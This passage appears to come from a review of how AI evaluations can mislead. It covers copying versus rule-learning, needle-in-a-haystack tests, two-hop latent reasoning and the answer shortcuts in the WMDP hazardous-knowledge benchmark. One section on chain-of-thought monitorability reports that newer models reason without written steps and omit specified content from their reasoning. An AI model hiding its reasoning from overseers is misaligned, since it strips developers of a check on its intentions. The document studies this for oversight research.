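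Copying probably does not account for the whole drop. On a task with two possible answers, this control gives every example the same answer, which is the wrong one for the question. That could mislead even a model that learns sensibly from examples. The control is fairer on tasks such as naming capitals, where each question has its own answer and nobody expects that answer to appear in the examples.

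Şahin and colleagues also trained a model in a way that rewarded copying much less. Whenever an induction head could have predicted the next token from an earlier pair of tokens, they left that token out of the training objective, which removed 31.7% of the tokens. After 5,000 training steps, the new model could continue a repeated random sequence only 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. A control model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, still succeeded 93.5% of the time.

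The model that copied less did about as well as the ordinary model on abstractive tasks, averaging 19.5% at the end of training. When the correct answer was absent from the examples, it reached 22.1%, seven points more than the ordinary model. It never showed the sudden improvement in using context that Olsson and colleagues had observed. Şahin and colleagues conclude that this improvement mostly reflected copying, and that models can learn to do abstractive tasks from examples without it. The accuracies are low because the models are small. The main results come from one training run of each kind, but two more runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

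### Do models use the labels in worked examples?

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Sewon Min, Xinxi Lyu and colleagues replaced the correct labels in worked examples with random ones, which ought to confuse a model that learns the task from those examples. Across twelve models, including GPT-3, accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks typically fell by no more than about five percentage points. The researchers concluded that the examples helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of an answer.

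Later studies limited that conclusion. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), Kang Min Yoo and colleagues found that results varied widely around the average, and that correct labels were important for some tasks and prompts. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues swapped the labels, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and vice versa. Small models mostly still gave the answers they had learned in earlier training. The largest models followed the swapped labels, and therefore scored below chance when graded against the true ones.

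Random labels contain no rule to follow, so a model that falls back on prior knowledge loses little accuracy, even if it could have learned a new rule from consistent examples. Swapped labels show whether a model follows the prompt or its prior knowledge, because the two lead to opposite answers.

However, a model can follow swapped labels by finding the most similar example and copying its label. Olsson and colleagues found an induction head that seemed to do something like this. They gave a model lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. When the model had to give the number, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. The head matched categories rather than exact words, and it often skipped lines that shared a word but belonged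 to another type. This is more abstract than copying after an exact match, but it still depends on the prompt containing a line of the same type.

### A test that separates copying from applying a rule

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where copying the most similar example gives the wrong answer. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words, and the model must combine two endings in a way the prompt has not shown. The table shows a shortened version of one prompt.

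| Words | Form |
|---|---|
| small dap | dap-il |
| big trum | trum-or |
| one fen | fen-um |
| many pab | pab-nak |
| small one gib | gib-il-um |
| small many vok | vok-il-nak |
| big one zud | zud-or-um |
| big many wug | ? |

"Big" adds "-or" and "many" adds "-nak", so the answer is "wug-or-nak". The researchers treat "big one zud" as the closest example because it shares the first requested word, "big". Copying its endings gives "wug-or-um" instead. The actual prompts had two examples of each kind in a random order, with new words and endings every time, so a model could not have memorised the answers.

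The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to these two answers:

P(copy) = *p*(copied answer) / (*p*(copied answer) + *p*(correct answer))

If a model gives "wug-or-um" a probability of 6% and "wug-or-nak" 2%, P(copy) is 0.75. P(copy) leaves out every other answer, so the study also recorded how often the correct form ranked first among the four possible combinations of endings, where chance is 25%. It also recorded how often the model wrote the correct form without seeing any options. The table shows eight of the 17 models.

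| Model | P(copy) | Correct form ranked first | Correct form written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.91 | 3% | 1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.58 | 11% | 1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.50 | 34% | 6% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 | 95% | 72% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% |

Six models had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight had 0.30 or less, and three fell in between. Size alone does not explain the differences, because Pythia 12B mostly preferred the copied answer while the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B preferred the correct one. Qwen3 1.7B ranked the correct form first on 86% of prompts but wrote it on only 43%. In most of its other attempts, it stopped after one ending. Some of these may be formatting errors, since half of the example lines in the prompt have only one ending.

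P(copy) doesn't show which part of the prompt determined the answer, so Yang and colleagues blocked attention from the answer position to either the "-um" in the closest example or the word "many" in the question. They measured how much each block changed the gap between the log-probabilities of the correct and copied answers. Their control score, *D*, is the size of the change from blocking "-um" minus the size of the change from blocking "many". A positive *D* means the closest example has more control over the answer than the question does, and a negative *D* means the reverse.

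For Pythia 2.8B, the gap was −2.1 nats, so the copied answer was about 8 times as likely as the correct one. Blocking the closest ending moved the gap to +2.6, making the correct answer more likely. Qwen3 8B's gap began at +8.9, and blocking "many" moved it to −1.5. Blocking unrelated lines made little difference.

### When control switches during training

Yang and colleagues also tested versions of OLMo-2 7B saved at different points in training. By about 340 billion tokens, the model could do each part of the task. It could repeat a new word, choose the right ending for a single feature and reproduce combinations that the prompt had shown. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, its answers began to follow the question rather than the closest example. But the correct form did not rank first more often than chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 1.8 trillion on a fresh set of prompts. The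 model began writing the correct form at least 15% of the time at about 3.6 trillion tokens.

At 630 billion tokens, the model still did no better than chance, but it had begun to rely more on the question than on the nearest example. An evaluator who checked only accuracy would have missed this change. For a dangerous capability, such a change might give some warning before scores rise, although Yang and colleagues tested only this artificial task.

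The switch often came before the rise in accuracy, but not always. Of 17 training runs, seven ended with above-chance accuracy. In all seven, *D* first became negative no later than the first saved version with above-chance accuracy, though in one of them it stayed near zero until after accuracy had risen. In the other ten runs, *D* never stayed negative. In another version of the task, which used short codes instead of word endings, the switch and the rise in accuracy came at about the same time. When the researchers trained Pythia 1.4B directly on the task, accuracy rose above chance at the same time as the switch or slightly before it.

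That last experiment also shows how quickly a model can stop copying. After only 50 training steps, Pythia 1.4B ranked the correct form first on more than 90% of prompts. Like BERT on HANS, it soon learned a task it had failed before.

### What makes it a good diagnostic item?

A consistent preference for "wug-or-um" points to a particular shortcut, because a model guessing at random would choose all four forms equally often. Changing the endings in every prompt rules out recall, and no example contains the whole answer because the question asks for an unseen combination. An evaluator could build similar items for a practical test by giving the model a worked case that resembles the question except for one detail that changes the answer.

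To check whether their results depended on the made-up endings, Yang and colleagues wrote another version of the test with real noun endings from Southern Quechua. A model might already know some Quechua, so they also tested the models without the examples, a partial-input baseline. All the models scored close to chance except OLMo-2 13B, which got 31%, and they left it out of the comparison. The remaining models ranked in roughly the same order as they had with the made-up endings.

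The Quechua items also show that a diagnostic item can underestimate a model's ability. When each ending was a separate token, Qwen3 8B and three related models ranked the correct form first on 83% to 100% of prompts. In standard spelling, where tokens often cross the boundary between the word and its ending, Qwen3 8B fell to 42%. Both versions tested the same rule, so the change in tokens probably made the rule harder for the model to apply.

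Training a model on a diagnostic item can make that item useless as a measure of broader ability. Yang and colleagues trained SmolLM2 1.7B, a small open model, on a billion more tokens, 3% of which came from documents that defined endings and then asked about them. The model then wrote the correct form 99% of the time, compared with about 1% after the same amount of ordinary text. In a separate experiment, they gave similar training to five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. All five then wrote the correct form at least 91% of the time, but none improved reliably across other tests of combining rules.

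The opposite also happened when SmolLM2 was trained on exercises that defined a term and asked a question about it. The model got better at following made-up or swapped labels, but its P(copy) on the word-ending task didn't change. Its accuracy with swapped labels rose by 3.6 to 13.6 percentage points on three datasets that were not in the exercises. Following the labels in a prompt and combining two of its rules seem to be separate skills, at least in a model of this size, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

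### Can evaluators detect copying from the heads?

A high score on random tokens shows that an induction head can take part in copying, but not that the head is necessary for a given task. Finding strong induction heads therefore doesn't prove that a model is copying.

Sabry and Belz added short snippets of repeated random tokens to the training data of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers than in models trained only on natural text, but the models were no better at learning from examples. The researchers then disabled the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, with a minimum of one, and tested the models on 19 simple tasks. At 0.13 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text lost 22.6% of its score, while the one trained on forward copying lost 4.9%. Sabry and Belz suggest that the extra training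 spread copying over several heads, so the remaining heads could take over when some were disabled.

The billion-parameter model trained on natural text lost 19.5% of its score when the researchers removed its top induction heads, compared with 4.0% when they removed the same number of random heads. Induction heads were therefore important for these tasks, but the model kept most of its score without them, either because other heads could copy or because it didn't need to copy.

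A 2025 study by Yin and Steinhardt, cited by Şahin and colleagues, found that *function-vector heads* contribute more than induction heads to learning from examples, so removing them can do more damage. These heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the capital", rather than a particular token. The study also found signs that some of them begin as induction heads and change during training, so a head that copied early on may do something else in the finished model.

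Disabling the copying heads may not reveal a hidden ability either. When Yang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 16 strongest induction heads in Pythia 2.8B with outputs from other prompts, the model reproduced combinations from the prompt 56% of the time, down from 81%, but wrote the correct unseen combination only 11% of the time, up from 5%. When the model was given the correct form up to the last ending, the same replacement raised its accuracy from 18% to 49%. Copying had hidden some of the model's ability to choose the right ending, but the model could still rarely build the whole word.

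In the same study, no group of five heads accounted for half the effect of blocking the relevant words in the prompt. Evaluators who want to know whether a model copied an answer will therefore usually learn more by changing or hiding the text it could have copied than by disabling individual heads. They can do this without access to the model's internals by deleting the suspected source from the prompt. With the full prompt, Pythia 2.8B favoured the copied answer by about 7 to 1. When Yang and colleagues deleted the closest example, it favoured the correct answer by about 4 to 1. Deleting two unrelated lines had almost no effect.

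## When does a long-document or multi-step test reduce to matching and recall?

Deleting the text a model might copy is easy when the prompt is a few lines long, but many tests now use prompts as long as a book. A model's *context window* is the most text it can take in at once, and many models have windows of 128,000 to a million tokens. Developers who advertise a window that long need some evidence that the model can use it.

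Evidence that a model can handle long documents usually comes from a *needle-in-a-haystack test*, which Greg Kamradt popularised in 2023. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. Kamradt used essays by the investor Paul Graham as the haystack. The tester varies the length of the haystack and the position of the needle to see where the model starts to miss it.

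Suppose the needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is "Which character lives next to the Semper Opera House?" A word processor's search function could find the sentence from the word "Semper", and the answer is the name in that sentence. A language model's attention heads can match repeated words in much the same way. A high score on such questions shows that the model can locate a string in a long text, but it is weak evidence that the model can find a passage by its meaning, which is what most people with a long document need.

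### Taking away the shared words

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) kept the needle about Yuki but used the question "Which character has been to Dresden?" The needle links Yuki to the Semper Opera House, which is in Dresden, so the answer is Yuki. The question and the needle share no words that would help a model find the match. In a harder version, the question names Saxony, the German state that contains Dresden.

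Most of the 13 models tested, all with advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens, did well on texts of under 1,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, roughly 24,000 words, 11 of the 13 scored less than half what they had on short texts. GPT-4o was one of the two exceptions, but it still fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Models that reasoned in writing before answering also got worse as the text grew.

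As a control, Modarressi and colleagues asked directly about the opera house, so that the question repeated words from the needle. Accuracy on the same needles then stayed high even in equally long texts, so length alone didn't cause the drop.

### Missing comprehension or a harder search?

A model that answers the Dresden question correctly in a short text must have learned where the opera house is and be able to draw the inference. Adding 30,000 tokens of unrelated prose doesn't remove that knowledge. Modarressi and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy on long texts to the attention mechanism, which has more trouble finding the relevant sentence in a long text when no words match. Among thousands of other tokens, the mechanism is much more likely to miss a weak link, such as the one between "Dresden" and "Semper Opera House", than an exact match.

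If search is the problem, telling the model what to look for should help most in long texts. Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues (2025) tried this on NoLiMa with two Anthropic models in *Tagging-Augmented Generation*. They first added definitions of relevant categories to the prompt, basing the categories on the benchmark's own keywords for its needles. They then also marked the haystack passages that belonged to those categories.

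| Model | Help given | 250 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none | 81.2% | 32.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | definitions | 91.3% | 36.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | definitions and marked passages | 87.5% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | none | 94.7% | 45.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | definitions | 97.1% | 49.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | definitions and marked passages | 95.2% | 52.4% |

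Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results fit the search explanation. Definitions and marks together raised its score by about half a point in the short text and seven points in the long one, though seven points is only about a seventh of what the model had lost. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about six points at both lengths, so the hints must have helped it with something besides search.

Changing a model's internals gives clearer support. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) uses the question to adjust how a model represents each token's position. This raised the average NoLiMa score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 28.5% to 46.1% across lengths of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Adjusting position encoding doesn't add any facts about opera houses, so the model probably already had the knowledge it needed for those extra answers.

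However, long inputs can also lower a model's accuracy when it has no trouble retrieving the information it needs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the information and the question in ordinary test problems. Separately, they asked the models to recite the information and the question word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, yet its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than without the filler. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and even when the researchers blocked all attention to the filler.

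The size of this effect varied widely. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost one point on the general-knowledge test and Claude 3.5 lost 68, while Gemini improved by six points on a maths test. Some of the larger drops may have had other causes, because a prompt that is mostly blank space is unusual. Still, if a model answers a question correctly in a short document but not in a long one, that alone doesn't show that it failed at search.

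### Newer models

The best models from 2025 onwards are much better at this. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) extended NoLiMa to documents of a million characters (roughly 260,000 tokens) and asked models to cite the lines that supported their answers. In one item, the document mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is "Which character cannot eat Brandade?" Brandade is a dish of salt cod.

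One version of the test adds a second sentence that states the missing general knowledge. Gemini 3 Flash cited the first sentence 99.5% of the time and the second 99.8%. GPT-5 cited them 95.1% and 98.6% of the time. These models can evidently find a sentence in a very long text without much help from shared words. Each length had only 16 combinations of needle and position, built from four needles, so small differences between models mean little.

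Two older models had a lopsided citation pattern that looks like word matching. OpenAI's o3-mini cited the second sentence 88.4% of the time and the first only 54.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also cited the second more often. The second sentence presumably names the dish, as the question does, while the first does not. GPT-4o had the opposite pattern, citing the first sentence 71.3% of the time and the second 20.9%. Banerjee and colleagues correctly count this as incomplete evidence, but a model that has already learned what is in brandade doesn't need the second sentence, so GPT-4o's low citation rate doesn't show that it couldn't find that sentence.

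In another version, the second sentence contradicts general knowledge, so a model must rely on the document rather than its memory. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash kept most of their accuracy. GLM-5.2, an open model, fell only from 79% to 72%, but GPT-OSS-120B fell from 28% to 8%. Items like this help evaluators separate reading from recall in long documents.

In the same study, the researchers tried a simple search that ranked every line of the document by its similarity to the question, using a standard embedding model (a program that turns text into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists). For two-step questions such as the one about brandade, they had to take more than 200,000 characters from a million-character document to be sure of including the needle. When the question was about fish-based meals, they needed far less text. An evaluator could run such a search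 on any long-document test, and if it ranks the needle near the top, the test is probably too easy.

The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Asking for citations raised the accuracy of the Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 percentage points on inputs of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, so an evaluator who asked only for the answer would have underestimated them.

Even a perfect NoLiMa score would leave much of long-document work untested. Jain and Velingker (2026) point out in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* that a model that has found the needle can ignore the rest of the text. Their tasks use word lists of about 128,000 tokens. In one task, the model has to find a run of words that contain certain strings. In a variant, it has to find *all* such runs, although the list still contains just one. The correct answer is the same, but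 the model must now rule out other runs in the rest of the list.

Most of the models tested, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did much worse on the variant, though Opus 4.6 did much better. A limit of 16,000 tokens per response may have cut some searches short. Tasks like this, where the answer depends on more than one place in the text, are better than needle tests for checking whether a model could piece together a procedure from details scattered across many papers.

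### Skipping a step in HotpotQA

A question written to require two facts can still be answerable from one. HotpotQA, a 2018 set of 113,000 questions, was meant to test whether a program could combine information from two Wikipedia articles. One question asks what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel to be in 1992. The program gets ten articles, two of which are relevant. It is supposed to learn from one that the father is Peter Schmeichel and from the other that he was voted the World's Best Goalkeeper.

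Suppose a multi-step question asks what someone's father was voted by the IFFHS in 1992, and the answer is in one of ten articles. A program can find it by searching for "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992", without working out who the father is, because nobody else in the articles was voted anything by the IFFHS that year. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, checked 50 questions of this type and found such a shortcut in 26 of them.

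To block the word-matching shortcut, researchers added decoys, which were copies of the article containing the answer with a different name and a false answer, such as "World's Best Defender". The original answer was still correct, but matching words now led to two candidates. A strong model of the time saw its score fall from 42.3% to 26.7%. After training on examples with decoys, it scored 37.7%.

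Jiang and Bansal also guarded against a shortcut that their own decoys might have introduced. The false names came from unrelated articles, so a model could have learned to ignore any article whose title appeared nowhere else. To prevent this, they added the real article with that title. Their models didn't seem to use this cue, but a later model might have.

### Chaining facts from memory

In HotpotQA, both facts are in the prompt. Another kind of two-step question, usually called *two-hop*, relies on facts from training. For example, a tester might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model has to recall that Johansson was born in 1984, then that the 1984 Games were in the United States. The year is the *bridge* between the two facts. If the model answers immediately, without writing "1984", it seems to have taken the first step internally.

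A model could answer "United States" without using any facts about the Olympics. Johansson is American and her name often appears near "United States", so the model may have learned that association. It could also guess the United States whenever a question asks for a country.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, measured how common the first problem was in an earlier dataset, Compositional Celebrities. They searched Dolma, a large public training corpus, and found at least one document containing both the person in the question and the answer for 85.3% of the questions, and for 100% of those about the capital of someone's country. A single shared document doesn't prove that any model used the association, but a correct answer can't rule out that it did.

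They then built a dataset with several filters:

1. They chose pairs of facts that are well known separately but that people rarely mention together. They left out cases where the name gives the bridge away, such as the University of Washington and the United States.
2. They removed every question whose starting point and answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. Of roughly 100,000 questions, 7,232 remained.
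3. They asked each model the question without the name, for example with "the person" in place of "Scarlett Johansson". If the model still got the answer, they dropped the question for that model. This is a partial-input baseline applied to single items.
4. They dropped answers in which the model wrote out the bridge or listed several candidates.

The score is the share of combined questions the model answers correctly, counting only those for which it gets both single facts right. The researchers call it *latent composability*, "latent" because the model doesn't write down the intermediate step. The table shows the score for the two best of 41 models and the make-up of the dataset.

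| Bridge | Share of dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 2% | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 96% | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 100% | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall figures are close to the figures for years because nearly all the questions are about years. Much of that imbalance comes from filtering, which left few country questions because people and countries appear together so often. This mix makes "about 8%" a misleading figure for how often these models could chain two facts. The country result held up when the researchers used Google Search to extend their check for shared documents to the whole web. They suspect that models do well on countries because training text so often presents facts about countries together.

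The average score on the same types of questions was about three times as high without the filters. Shortcuts probably explain much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. Famous people appear alongside more things, so the filters tend to leave questions about obscure people. A model may know an obscure person's birth year well enough to state it when asked, but not well enough to use it as a step towards another answer.

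The clearest evidence that even a weak model can sometimes chain two facts internally came from OLMo 7B, a small model. Because all its training data is public, the researchers could confirm that it had never seen a question's starting point and answer in the same training sequence. Of the 110 questions where it learned both facts and didn't seem to be guessing, it answered 13 correctly at some point in training. In 12 of those 13, it learned the individual facts before the combination.

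Evaluators who invent the facts in a test do not need to search a corpus to check whether a model has seen the first and last items together. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2025), Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B on invented facts. When both facts were invented and came from separate documents, the models could not combine them without writing out the steps. They could do so when one fact was invented and the other was real, which is hard to explain except by internal reasoning.

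The failure with two invented facts is harder to interpret. A model sees a real fact in many documents and wordings, while fine-tuning on a small set of artificial sentences may store an invented fact in a form that is difficult to use. Balesni and colleagues warn about such spurious failures as well as spurious successes. An evaluator who relied only on invented facts might have concluded that models couldn't do two-hop reasoning without writing out the intermediate step, which was false even then.

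### Why unwritten steps matter for oversight

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that overseers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave. They consider this monitoring promising but imperfect, and warn that it may not last. Monitoring is most useful when the model can't do the dangerous part of its planning without writing it out.

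In 2024, GPT-4o combined 92.8% of the fact pairs when it could write out the steps and 7.6% when it couldn't. This was reassuring because it suggested that the model needed to write out its reasoning, where developers could read it. Shortcuts in a two-hop test inflate the second score, so models look less dependent on writing than they are. Spurious failures lower that score and make models look more dependent than they are, which is the worse mistake if developers then rely on reading the reasoning.

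Models can now do far more without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that some have weakened faster than they expected.

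In one AISI test, models had to solve maths problems without showing any working. As 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

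The 40 minutes measure how hard the problems are for a student, but a model may need far fewer steps if it knows a theorem that makes the solution short. Recall could also inflate the figure, because competition problems and their solutions circulate widely online, and a model that remembers an answer doesn't have to work it out. Contamination with whole test items is a problem for every kind of test. An evaluator could use problems written after the model's training ended, which would be the equivalent of filtering for shared documents, or change the numbers in a known problem so that the remembered answer is wrong.

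Recall seems unlikely to account for the whole trend, because changes to a model's design affect it too. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that some architecture changes improved a model's ability to reason without written steps, as did lower *perplexity* in the base model (the model before fine-tuning). Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers more than once and so can perform more steps of computation before it writes a token.

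The link with perplexity could partly reflect memorisation, because a model that predicts text better has usually also memorised more of it. Some of its improvement on unwritten problems could therefore come from remembering answers or intermediate results. If the link were just as strong on newly written problems, memorised answers could not explain it.

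## How do multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge give away their answers?

A multiple-choice test shows the correct answer next to several wrong ones, so a model can pass by telling them apart, even if it could not have produced the answer itself. Evaluators use the format anyway because a program can mark thousands of answers in seconds. One of the most widely used public tests of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), in which every question has four options.

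*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The researchers could not publish questions about how to make a weapon, so they asked about knowledge that comes before, is close to or forms part of the dangerous knowledge. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at least two experts checked each one, and the set cost more than $200,000. The original paper describes 4,157 questions. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) reports that the current version has 3,668, with 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security.

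Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that one with a high score may still be unable to put the facts together. Researchers mostly use WMDP to check whether a safeguard has produced a low score. The safeguard may be *data filtering*, which removes text on dangerous topics before training, or *unlearning*, which trains a finished model to lose its knowledge of them.

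Li and colleagues' unlearning method cut the biosecurity score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Li and colleagues also tried 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Scores on the private and public questions were similar both before and after unlearning, which they took as evidence that WMDP is a reasonable proxy. But the private questions were written through the same process and in the same format, so a cue in the options could have raised both scores.

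Later work often treats a score near chance as success. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) counts lower WMDP accuracy as stronger forgetting, and *EvoMU* (2026) defines its forgetting score as 1 minus the accuracy. On that scale, random guessing scores 0.75, and a model could do much better only by recognising the right answers and avoiding them. *SHRED* (2026) reports that many WMDP questions depend on knowledge outside the texts that researchers use for unlearning, so a method could remove everything in those texts and still leave the accuracy well above chance.

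### Answering without the question

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest option got 46% of WMDP's 1,273 biosecurity questions right. The paper tested data filtering by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents that contained two or more terms from a list of 6,178, mostly from biology.

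That figure makes scores near chance harder to interpret. A model that had lost only its knowledge of biology could still pick the longest option. If an unlearned model scores 29%, either it never used that cue or unlearning also damaged its ability to handle multiple-choice questions. Li and colleagues' unlearned models wrote gibberish when an automated attack tried to extract two of the answers, which suggests some such damage.

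O'Brien and colleagues then gave three other models the options without the questions, much as Poliak and colleagues had hidden the premises of inference problems. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.67% right, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, so that model had probably not memorised the answers.

All three models answered the same 405 questions (31.81%) correctly. If their correct answers had been independent of each other, all three would have been right on only about 179 questions, so they were probably responding to similar features of the options. O'Brien and colleagues classed those 405 as shortcut questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" set.

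A question stayed in the robust set if even one of the three models missed it. The published percentages imply that the three models got about 34%, 29% and 27% of the robust questions right from the options alone. Another model might do better, because the set was filtered using only these three models' answers.

### How the shortcut affected the measured safeguard

The table shows how O'Brien and colleagues' models scored when they could see the questions. For the weak filter, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. The last column gives scores on a fill-in version of the test, explained below. Gemma-3 4B is a small Google model included for comparison.

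| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions | 1,076 fill-in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |

Strong filtering lowered accuracy by about 24 percentage points on the shortcut questions and 8.5 on the robust ones (7.6 according to other results in the paper). The model answered about 98 fewer shortcut questions and 74 fewer robust ones correctly. The shortcut questions make up less than a third of the test but account for more than half of the measured drop.

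The unfiltered model scored only 18 points above chance on the robust questions, compared with 48 points on the shortcut questions, so the smaller drop on the robust questions doesn't mean that filtering worked less well there. Strong filtering removed 47% of the margin above chance on the robust questions and 50% on the shortcut questions, so by this measure the shortcut made little difference to its result. The shortcut made more difference for the weak filter, which removed about half of the margin on the robust questions but only a third on the shortcut questions. The strong filter looks slightly better on the whole test, while the weak filter is ahead on the robust set by about seven questions, which is too few to matter.

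A likely explanation for the filtered model's 24-point drop on the shortcut questions is that answering without the question still uses some knowledge of the subject. If the model had only been choosing the longest option, its score should have barely changed, because that habit takes no biology and the model's general abilities were almost unaffected. Suppose the options are "It makes its own light", "It is larger than the Earth", "It reflects sunlight" and "It is made of gas". Anyone who guesses that the subject is the Moon, and knows a little astronomy, can pick the third.

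This explanation is an inference from the figures. O'Brien and colleagues treat the gap between the two groups as confirmation that the test contains exploitable patterns. But the inference has a weakness because the models in the table could see the questions. The unfiltered models may therefore have answered the shortcut questions from facts that the filter removed. Giving the filtered and unfiltered models only the options would be a more direct test.

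It would also supply the right shortcut rate for the formula in the opening section. Using OLMo's 50% as that rate gives a capability of about 5% for the unfiltered model and an impossible −20% for the strongly filtered one. The filtered model evidently couldn't use the options as well as the much larger OLMo, so an evaluator has to measure the rate on the model under test.

Filtering might also have removed exam-style text, leaving the model worse at multiple choice in general. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that their list of terms flagged. Both models gained about two points on the robust questions, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between them.

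### Taking the options away

In the fill-in version, the prompt contains only the question. A program computes the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, adjusts it for length, and counts the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. Without the adjustment, long answers would nearly always lose, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. For example, a two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 has a total probability of 0.1. A four-token answer with a probability of 0.4 for each token has a total of only about 0.026, but it has the higher geometric mean per token, 0.40 compared with 0.32.

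O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to identify 197 questions that make no sense without the options, and left them out. Some had options such as "both A and C", which refer to other options. Others asked which of the four was the best or most likely, and the best of four may not be the best overall.

Strong filtering lowered the model's score on the remaining 1,076 questions from 36.3% to 24.4%, no better than guessing. The fill-in results therefore suggest that filtering removed all the knowledge the test could detect, while the results on the robust questions suggest that it removed about half. The filtered model's remaining success on multiple choice may have come from comparing the options, or the fill-in version may fail to detect some of the model's remaining knowledge.

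A failed experiment by O'Brien and colleagues supports the first explanation. They trained filtered models on biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be false, expecting the models to know even less afterward. Scores often rose instead. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit cues in the test.

Evidence for the second comes from *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had a model solve maths problems in its own words, then measured how well other scoring methods agreed with those results on which problems it could solve. Fill-in scoring reached only 0.07, compared with 0.26 for ordinary multiple choice, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Maths may be an unfair test, because fill-in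 scoring doesn't let the model work out the answer first. The method may be better suited to single facts about biology, but a score no better than chance is still weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

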